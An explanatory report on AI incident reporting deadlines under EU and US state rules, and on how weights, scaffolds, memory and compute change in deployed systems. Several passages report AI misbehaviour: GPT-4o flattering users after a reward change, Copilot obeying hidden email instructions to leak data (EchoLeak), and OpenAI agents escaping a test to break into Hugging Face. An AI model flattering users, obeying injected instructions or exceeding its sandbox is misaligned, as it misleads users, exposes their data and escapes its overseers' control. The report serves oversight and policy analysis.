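# AI incident reporting deadlines and the speed at which deployed AI systems change

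## What an incident report is and what can change in a deployed system

An AI incident report is a notice in which a company tells a public authority that one of its AI systems has caused or contributed to serious harm. Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations already have formal incident reporting systems. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that investigators in those fields use detailed data on accidents and near misses to find root causes. AI companies only recently came under comparable duties. European and Californian rules now give them between 24 hours and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the rule and the severity of the harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), one of the European duties is meant to detect risks early, ensure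 accountability, enable quick action and build public trust in the technology.

A two-week reporting deadline suits a product that stays the same during that time, but an AI system may change. Its developer can retrain it, its stored notes grow as people use it, and engineers revise the software around it. The EU's legal definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". By the time an authority receives a report, the system that caused the harm may no longer be running in the same form.

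### Three sets of rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents (Future of Life Institute, *Sharing of information on serious incidents*). A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. "High-risk" is a legal class that includes software for screening job applicants. Reports go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 was originally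 due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers the models on which such systems run. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its chairs drafted it on the assumption that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Signatories send their reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and where applicable to national authorities. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI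 Act*, requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the first US state law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It binds frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or to another suitable authority when lives are in immediate danger. The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the duty to "critical safety incidents", a much shorter list than the European one:

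- tampering with a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test, that materially raises catastrophic risk

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

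### What makes up a deployed system

A deployed system is a model in use together with its scaffold, memory, tools and computing budget. Each can change while the others stay the same.

The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns an input into an output. They stay fixed while people use the system and change when the developer trains the model further, which some developers do repeatedly after release, often with data from users (continual training). A developer can also replace a product's weights without changing its name. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and the updated model flattered users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but together may have caused the flattery.

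The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores its state, when a check runs, how the agent recovers from a failure and when it must stop. Definitions this broad also include memory, tools and computing budget. These are worth separating because different people change them, and some change without anyone deciding to change them.

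One small part of the scaffold is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every user's request. In May 2025, somebody edited a few lines of the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This change in behavior required no training run.

Memory is text, files or records that a system stores during use and reads later, while its weights stay fixed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists user preferences, records of earlier tasks, resolved ambiguities and facts about the field of work as typical contents. The paper treats skills, the stored written procedures an agent loads for a particular kind of task, as a separate category. However, running a skill leaves traces that later become memory, and what the agent retrieves from memory can influence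 which skills it uses next. Memory builds up separately for each customer as the agent works, without anyone releasing an update, so two companies that buy the same product on the same day can have rather different agents a month later.

An agent acts through tools such as a browser, a programming environment, a mailbox or a bank account. Many of these tools belong to third parties, who can change or restrict them without telling the provider. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a client's order history but gives generic advice whenever a usage limit blocks the lookup. Its answers then get worse even though the agent itself has not changed.

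The computing budget is the amount of computation that the agent may spend on a task. A larger budget lets it reason for longer or attempt the task several times, which can raise its performance. The provider can often change the budget through a setting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium in March 2026 to cut waiting times, and users soon complained that the agent felt less intelligent. Within weeks, Anthropic also introduced a faulty caching change and added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter. Anthropic stated that its API, through which other companies' software reaches the models directly, was unaffected, so the problems came from the product around the model.

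Anthropic itself took some time to work this out. Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule. The company wrote that the complaints were at first hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, and that neither internal use nor its tests initially reproduced the problem. An outside authority working from a written report will find it harder to say which change caused a decline than a company with full access to its own product.

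Only the weights require training to change. The other four parts can change without a new model release, and Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from such changes. The Code of Practice takes the same view of risk. It instructs signatories to consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available in use when they assess a model, and it lists further training, additional tools and more computation as changes that may materially affect the model's capabilities.

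### From incident to remedy

Several stages lie between an incident and its remedy, and the reporting deadline starts to run partway through them. The event is when the system does damage. Detection is when a user, a journalist, a monitoring program or the deployer notices it. "Deployer" is EU law's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Awareness is when the company that has to report learns of the incident. That company sends a first report, which all three sets of rules allow it to complete or amend later. The authority may then take action. The remedy might be a corrected scaffold, a cleared memory, retrained weights or a rollback to an earlier version.

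In practice a company may well apply the remedy before it reports, which can make the causes of the incident harder to establish. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action without delay. It also requires the provider to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft repaired the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse the case from public information and concluded that an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces, and a log of changes to the defences, including the repair. Without those, nobody outside the company could establish why the assistant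 had followed the instructions or whether the repair was adequate.

Two intervals make up the time from event to first report. The detection delay is the time between the incident and the moment the developer learns of it. The reporting window is the longest time that the rule then allows. For a company that meets its deadline:

time from event to first report ≤ detection delay + reporting window

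The law limits how long a provider can take to report an incident after learning of it, but sets no number of days for learning of it, so a provider that learns of a death six weeks after it happened and then reports within the window has met its deadline. The Code tries to shorten this delay by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports and to tell outsiders which reporting channels they can use. Recital 10 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute edition, warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory becomes aware of an incident. Logs are also kept for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing.

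### An office agent from day 0 to day 15

In a hypothetical case, a software firm (the provider) sells an office agent that runs on a model licensed from a large AI developer. One of its customers (the deployer) uses the agent for correspondence, calendars and a first screening of job applications. The screening use makes the system high-risk. The agent has persistent memory, and the provider updates the scaffold weekly.

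Some weeks before the incident, a recruiter tells the agent that for one urgent post she wants candidates with no gaps in their employment. The agent stores this as a general preference. On day 0 it screens applications for a different post and rejects every applicant who has taken parental leave. We assume that this breaches EU rules on equal treatment and so counts as a serious incident. An applicant complains the same afternoon and the customer alerts the provider, so the detection delay is close to zero, about as short as it could be in a real case. The provider investigates and reports on day 15, the deadline for a harm of this kind.

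| Part of the system | Day 0: the agent sends the rejections | Day 15: the authority receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version licensed from the model developer | The same version |
| Scaffold | Current weekly version | Two weekly updates later |
| Memory | Holds the mistaken preference | Holds it still, along with notes from two more weeks of work |
| Tools | Mail, calendar, applicant database | The same, but the database supplier has changed its search function |
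| Computing budget | Standard | Higher, after the second update |

The model's weights have not changed, and an authority that asked only for the model's name would get an accurate answer of little use. Suppose the second update changed how the agent loads old notes. An inspector who tested the agent on day 15 might see it screen applicants fairly and find no fault, even though the mistaken preference was still in its memory and a later update could make the agent act on it again. The inspector would also learn nothing about the agents of the provider's other customers, which have their own memories.

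The three regimes also treat this case differently. The provider owes a report under Article 73. If the model's developer has signed the Code, it may owe a separate report to the AI Office, because the Code's list of harms also includes breaches of fundamental-rights rules. Cal OES would normally receive no report, since no one has died or been injured and nothing on California's list has occurred.

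Even a diligent report may not make clear which version of the agent was involved. The Code requires the first report to identify the model, but its glossary allows "model" to refer to many versions, including versions with access to different tools. SB 53 prescribes four items for Cal OES's reporting mechanism, none of which is a version number. They are the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every report give the exact model and system version, and that developers keep change logs covering both training and scaffold code. Such a log would record the two weekly updates in the example, but the notes the agent wrote to itself between updates would appear, if anywhere, in its activity logs.

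The Commission's aims for reporting also depend on different versions of the agent. Accountability requires information about the day 0 version, which rejected the applicants, while quick action requires information about the day 15 version, which an authority could still restrict or have corrected. By then, the agent may have screened the applicants for several more posts. The harm a report can still prevent may therefore depend on which version it describes.

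## What each deadline requires and when its clock starts

The provider in the office-agent example had 15 days to report because nobody had died and no power grid had failed. The limit would have been 10 days for a death and two days for a failed power grid. Under Article 73, the clock starts on the day a company becomes aware of an incident. Under the Code of Practice, it starts on the day the company becomes aware that its own model was involved, and under SB 53, on the day a developer discovers the incident. If a company needs a week to connect a harm to a model, these dates can be several days apart.

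### Article 73: report at once, and within 15 days at the latest

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, even if its investigation is unfinished. If the software firm's engineers had traced the rejections to the stored preference on day 3, the firm would have had to report that day.

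Two groups of incidents have shorter deadlines. When a person has died, the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link between the system and the death, and within 10 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms individuals in several member states. If a weekly scaffold update had made the office agent reject parents in five countries, the provider might have had two days to report instead of 15.

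When the 15 days start is open to some argument, but the limit makes sense only if they start when the provider becomes aware of the event itself. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, so a 15-day limit that began at that moment would add nothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) instead describes the deadlines as running once a provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. On that reading, a provider that finds no likely link for a month has a month before the count begins. The definition of a serious incident gives this reading some support. It covers only incidents that lead to a listed harm, so a provider unsure of the link can argue that it does not yet know of a serious incident.

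According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as possible incidents or malfunctions. A provider has to report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms. The harm can be indirect. The Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* gives the example of a person who causes serious damage by acting on a faulty output.

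The deployer often learns of an incident first. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer. This is probably why Article 73 counts its deadlines from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the software firm in the example had gone bankrupt, its customer would have had to file the report. The customer would know what the recruiter had told the agent, but would probably not have the provider's change logs.

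Article 73 does not list what a report must include, but the European Commission published a draft template alongside its draft guidance. The first report may be incomplete. A complete one must follow, but Article 73 sets no deadline for it, which leaves room for a long investigation. According to Gazeta Prawna, finding the cause of an AI failure may require a company to analyse logs, input data, updates and users' behavior, and to work with other providers.

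Under the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), some reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority, but the deadlines stay the same. The change covers high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company or corporate group developed, with exceptions that include systems for critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also covers any high-risk system that is or forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. The software firm in the example licensed its model from another company, so it would report to a national authority. If the model's developer had sold the office agent itself, the AI Office would have received the report and passed the relevant information to the authority of the country where that developer, or its legal representative, is based.

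### Whether Article 73 applies yet

On paper, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to Chapter IX of the EU AI Act and the Omnibus postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The postponed sections classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties attached to them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already covers.

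In practice the reporting duty has been postponed too. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Under the Omnibus's new Article 111(2), the whole Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Every stand-alone high-risk system now in use falls into that group. Together, these provisions appear to mean that a provider whose screening agent breaches equality law in October 2026 has no duty to report it under Article 73, although the Omnibus does not state this outright. The deployer's duty to inform the provider, in Article 26, is also postponed.

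Other dates in the Omnibus fit this reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on post-market monitoring plans, through which a provider would normally learn of incidents. New machinery rules, which must reflect Article 73, have to apply by 2 August 2028.

Under Article 111(2), a screening agent released in November 2027 stays outside the reporting duty until its design changes significantly, or "substantially", as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts it. The article does not explain how to count a series of small changes. Fifty weekly scaffold updates might greatly alter an agent without any one of them being significant, and the notes an agent adds to its own memory are hardly a design change. An agent could therefore become very different from the one its provider released and still be exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities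 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes.

The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The EU AI Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the draft, and it is unclear whether a final text has followed. The dispute over when the 15 days begin will remain open until the Commission issues final guidance.

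### A timetable borrowed from medical devices

Article 73's deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days have a precedent in EU medical device law. Article 87 of Regulation 2017/745 gives a device manufacturer 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. As in Article 73, the manufacturer must report immediately once it finds a causal link between the device and the incident reasonably possible, and it may send an incomplete first report. The two articles are too similar in structure for coincidence, and Article 73's tenth paragraph refers to the device regulation, although Article 73 does not name Article 87 as its model.

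Under Article 87, a manufacturer that is unsure whether it has to report an incident must report it anyway, within the same time limit. Article 73 has no such rule for providers of AI systems, so they have more room to wait while they investigate.

The device timetable assumes that the product stays the same during the investigation. If an infusion pump delivers the wrong dose, the manufacturer can identify it by model and batch, and a laboratory can examine it. Other pumps from the same batch probably share the defect. More patients may be exposed during a 15-day investigation, but the evidence stays much the same, and the report describes the pumps that hospitals are still using. Article 89 of the device regulation relies on this when it bars manufacturers from altering "the device or a sample of the batch concerned" before they inform the authorities.

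Article 73 contains nearly the same ban but does not mention batches. The omission is sensible because two customers' agents may share a version number but have different memories. However, the ban covers only *investigations* that alter the system. On a literal reading, routine weekly updates and an agent's changes to its own notes could continue throughout the 15 days and destroy the evidence the ban is meant to preserve.

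Device law can handle some change. It also covers software, which manufacturers update regularly, and it treats each release as an identifiable version. New weights and new scaffolds could fit that approach if the provider logged them. Memory fits it poorly because it changes without a release.

### General-purpose models: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and National Law Review lists their reporting obligations among the requirements that remain on the original timetable. The European reporting duty that matters now is therefore Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. It is also vague about what providers must report, partly because the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*,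 while Article 55 concerns *models*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the law as not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

It is also unclear what counts as a report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on hacking incidents in 2026 before making them public. Euractiv reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on a later incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

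The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so experts doubt whether it covers harm done by a model still under test, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official said the Act does apply if such a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's best-known incident of the year was reportable but that future ones may not be.

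For companies that have signed it, the Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with specific time limits. Measure 9.3, in the Future of Life Institute edition, sets a limit of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for breaches of fundamental-rights rules. These limits match Article 73's, and the Code adds a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. The same four limits appear in act legal's description of the Commission's template for such reports. The Code allows delay in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

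A signatory's time limit starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that a man has died after long conversations with a companionship app. The developer of the underlying model reads the article but does not know which model the app uses. On Thursday the app's maker confirms that it uses the developer's model, and the 10 days start then. The developer need not wait for proof that the model caused the death, since a reasonable suspicion is enough. Model developers often sell to firms that put their own name on the product, so a developer may learn of a harm several days before it learns that its model was involved.

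The first report must contain seven items, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

- the start and end dates of the incident
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's involvement
- what the signatory has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The signatory must record as missing anything it does not yet know. The root cause analysis can come later. It describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. The signatory can also wait to report patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

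The root cause analysis in a report could cover an agent's memory. When an agent retrieves a stored note, the scaffold places it in the model's input, so an accurate account of the inputs would include the recruiter's mistaken preference. But the signatory could report those inputs only if it had them. If a customer runs the agent and keeps the memory on the customer's own servers, the model developer may have a record of the requests it received, or may already have deleted them.

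Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken steps to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If a signatory resolves an incident with a 15-day limit 12 weeks after learning of its model's involvement, the first report is due by day 15, updates by days 43 and 71, and the final report by day 144. The signatory must include the root cause analysis in an update if it has one by then, but otherwise the AI Office may wait nearly five months for it. The Code also allows a signatory to include similar incidents that occur within the reporting window in its report on the first. If an agent repeats a harm while its developer investigates, the AI Office may therefore receive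 one report about several events.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 sets two time limits in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The developer can choose to amend its report if it learns more. The law encourages but does not require reports on less powerful general-purpose models.

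The 24-hour limit applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that few events qualify, because three of the four categories in the definition require actual harm. If a developer finds that thieves have copied a model's weights and are preparing an attack with them, it has no duty to report this under section 22757.13 until somebody is hurt, even though the danger is imminent.

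The fourth category, deception by a model against its own developer, requires no injury, but the deception must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone or had simply used every available means to finish their task. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the condition about evaluations was arguably met. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to show, since the damage was limited and nobody was injured. They concluded that California might not have required a report.

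Arnold and Llerena object that this puts the steps in the wrong order. A developer must often investigate to establish whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has risen, and reports are meant to bring such information to light. The need to investigate may also affect the deadline, because the statute does not specify whether a developer "discovers" an incident of this kind when it learns of the event or when it recognises that the event qualifies. If the latter, the 15 days start only when the developer judges the risk to be materially higher, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline.

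Even a prompt report to Cal OES may contain little, since the form omits both the system's version and the state of its memory. Federal rules could one day replace the Californian ones. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that declares that it intends to follow that document then complies with section 22757.13 by meeting it.

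According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the threshold is equally high in all three states. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred. A company operating in both New York and California could therefore have to report to New York 12 days before its California deadline.

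### Harm starts the clock, a change in capability does not

Suppose a developer raises a coding agent's computing budget, and the agent can now break into corporate networks it could not breach the week before. The developer notices this in its own tests, and nobody has yet misused the agent. Article 73 does not apply because no incident has led to a listed harm. The Code does not require an incident report either, and SB 53 requires one only if the agent has also deceived its developer. Separate provisions of the Code may oblige a developer to reassess a model when its capabilities change, but the incident reporting deadlines do not apply to them.

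The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory must report patterns of near misses only when the patterns can reasonably be connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

None of these rules requires a developer to file an incident report merely because it learns that its system has become more dangerous. Two categories come closest, but both still require an event, such as a theft or an act of deception. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is injured, so a signatory whose weights are stolen has five days to tell the AI Office. The same theft would not count under California's SB 53 without a death or injury. SB 53's deception category covers behavior that shows a raised risk of catastrophe before the catastrophe happens.

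Tying reports to harm makes sense because an injury or a failed power grid is easier to recognise than a rise in capability, whose measurement depends on the test and the tester's effort. Developers also change their systems so often that reporting every change would overwhelm the authorities. But the harm may come long after the change that made it possible. In the office-agent example, the recruiter's remark entered the agent's memory weeks before day 0. That triggered no reporting duty, and if the agent had screened no applications in the meantime, nobody would have had reason to report it.

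The table gives the rules as of October 2026. A dash marks a point that Arnold and Llerena's comparison of the state laws does not cover.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Window | Recipient | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027 at the earliest) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Awareness of the incident; report at once when a causal link is likely | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some systems | No list in the article; may be incomplete | Complete report, no date set |
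| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Not specified |
| Code of Practice, Measures 9.2 and 9.3 | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness that the signatory's model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other listed harms | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Seven items, including the model, the harm and the chain of events | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
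| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Cal OES | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Optional amended report |
| California, SB 53, imminent danger | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | Police or another appropriate authority | No list in the statute | Optional amended report |
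| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined as in SB 53 | Determination that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, as announced in December 2025 | State of New York | Little more than the date and a brief summary | — |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident, defined as in SB 53 | — | — | — | Little more than the date and a brief summary | — |

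## How quickly a deployed model's weights are replaced

In the office-agent example, the model's weights were the same on day 15 as on day 0. This is realistic for many products, because most models do not learn from their users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust the weights in large steps before deployment, and that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. But OpenAI has often replaced a model's weights within weeks, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has done so several times a day.

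### From feedback to new weights

The steps for replacing a model's weights are much the same at any pace. The developer collects examples of good and bad output, such as answers written by people, users' ratings, or records of what users did with the model's work. In supervised training, it uses them to compute a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from an example answer. In reinforcement learning, it uses them to compute a reward, which is higher for output the developer wants. An algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss or raise the reward, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The developer then saves a complete copy of the new weights, called a checkpoint, tests it, and directs users' requests to it.

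OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a pre-trained model, trains it on a broad set of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one candidate. The candidate then goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and safety tests. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new model and OpenAI compares their reactions with everyone else's. The post does not give the length of any step, so the pace of replacement must be inferred from release dates.

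### Updates under an unchanged name

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list many updates that changed a ChatGPT model without changing its name. The table shows the number of days between these updates. The release date of GPT-5.5 Instant comes from iClarified's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT With Improved Accuracy and Memory Controls* (2026).

| Name in ChatGPT | Dates of releases and updates | Days between them |
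|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024; 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025 | 22, 78, 70, 57, 29 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 and 16 March 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 and 28 May 2026 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Chat version | 9 July and 6 August 2026 | 28 |

The median interval between GPT-4o updates was 57 days, and each of the three models from 2026 changed within a month of its release. These figures are approximate because OpenAI does not always state whether an update involved new training, and its release notes may omit some changes. For example, OpenAI labelled a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant as a system prompt update, but said only that the March change to GPT-5.3 Instant improved the tone of follow-ups.

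A model's name can refer to two sets of weights on the same day. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version tuned for everyday conversation, which only the Chat part of ChatGPT would use. Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and programming, kept the existing version. An incident report that named "GPT-5.6 Sol" in August 2026 would not have identified which version was involved.

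Companies that build on a model through the API can sometimes choose whether to receive such updates. When OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, developers could access the new version as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Names like this always point to the newest version. OpenAI also offers models with a date in their name, which stay fixed. The software firm in the office-agent example could therefore keep the same weights for months, or get new ones during an investigation without asking for them.

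### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented update of this kind made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Complaints came at once, and on Friday someone wrote on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and Altman said so publicly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the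 service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and Altman said paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

The update took about a day to reach everyone. OpenAI then spent roughly three days noticing the problem and deciding what to do, and about a day withdrawing the update. The whole episode took less than half of a 15-day reporting window. In that time, the flattery was more than an annoyance. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication.

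In the statement that Fortune quoted, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", and Friday's complaint was about how the model had felt "lately", although the rollout had only just finished. Some of the flattery therefore probably arrived with an earlier update, perhaps the one of 27 March, in which case OpenAI took weeks to recognise it.

OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the flattery. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. According to a comment in Fortune's report, a flattering answer probably wins when people compare two answers side by side, but users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Some of OpenAI's expert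 testers did find that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its word for this behavior, and it trusted the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions.

In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes to the model's responses, but not the new reward. It later wrote that it had not announced the update more prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to test for sycophancy, to hold back a model over behavior problems even when the A/B results are good, and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

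OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had an earlier version that worked and because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people. A fault that appears only in rare requests, such as requests for help planning a cyberattack, would produce few complaints, and the people who benefited from it would not report it. The rollback restored only the weights. The update had changed when ChatGPT saves memories, and OpenAI did not say in its account what happened to the memories saved in those days.

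### Training on live usage

Cursor has published the shortest intervals between weight replacements. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on which suggestions people want. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains on this data in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Plushcap (2025), a site that tracks company blogs, dates the post to September 2025.

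In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, then:

expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

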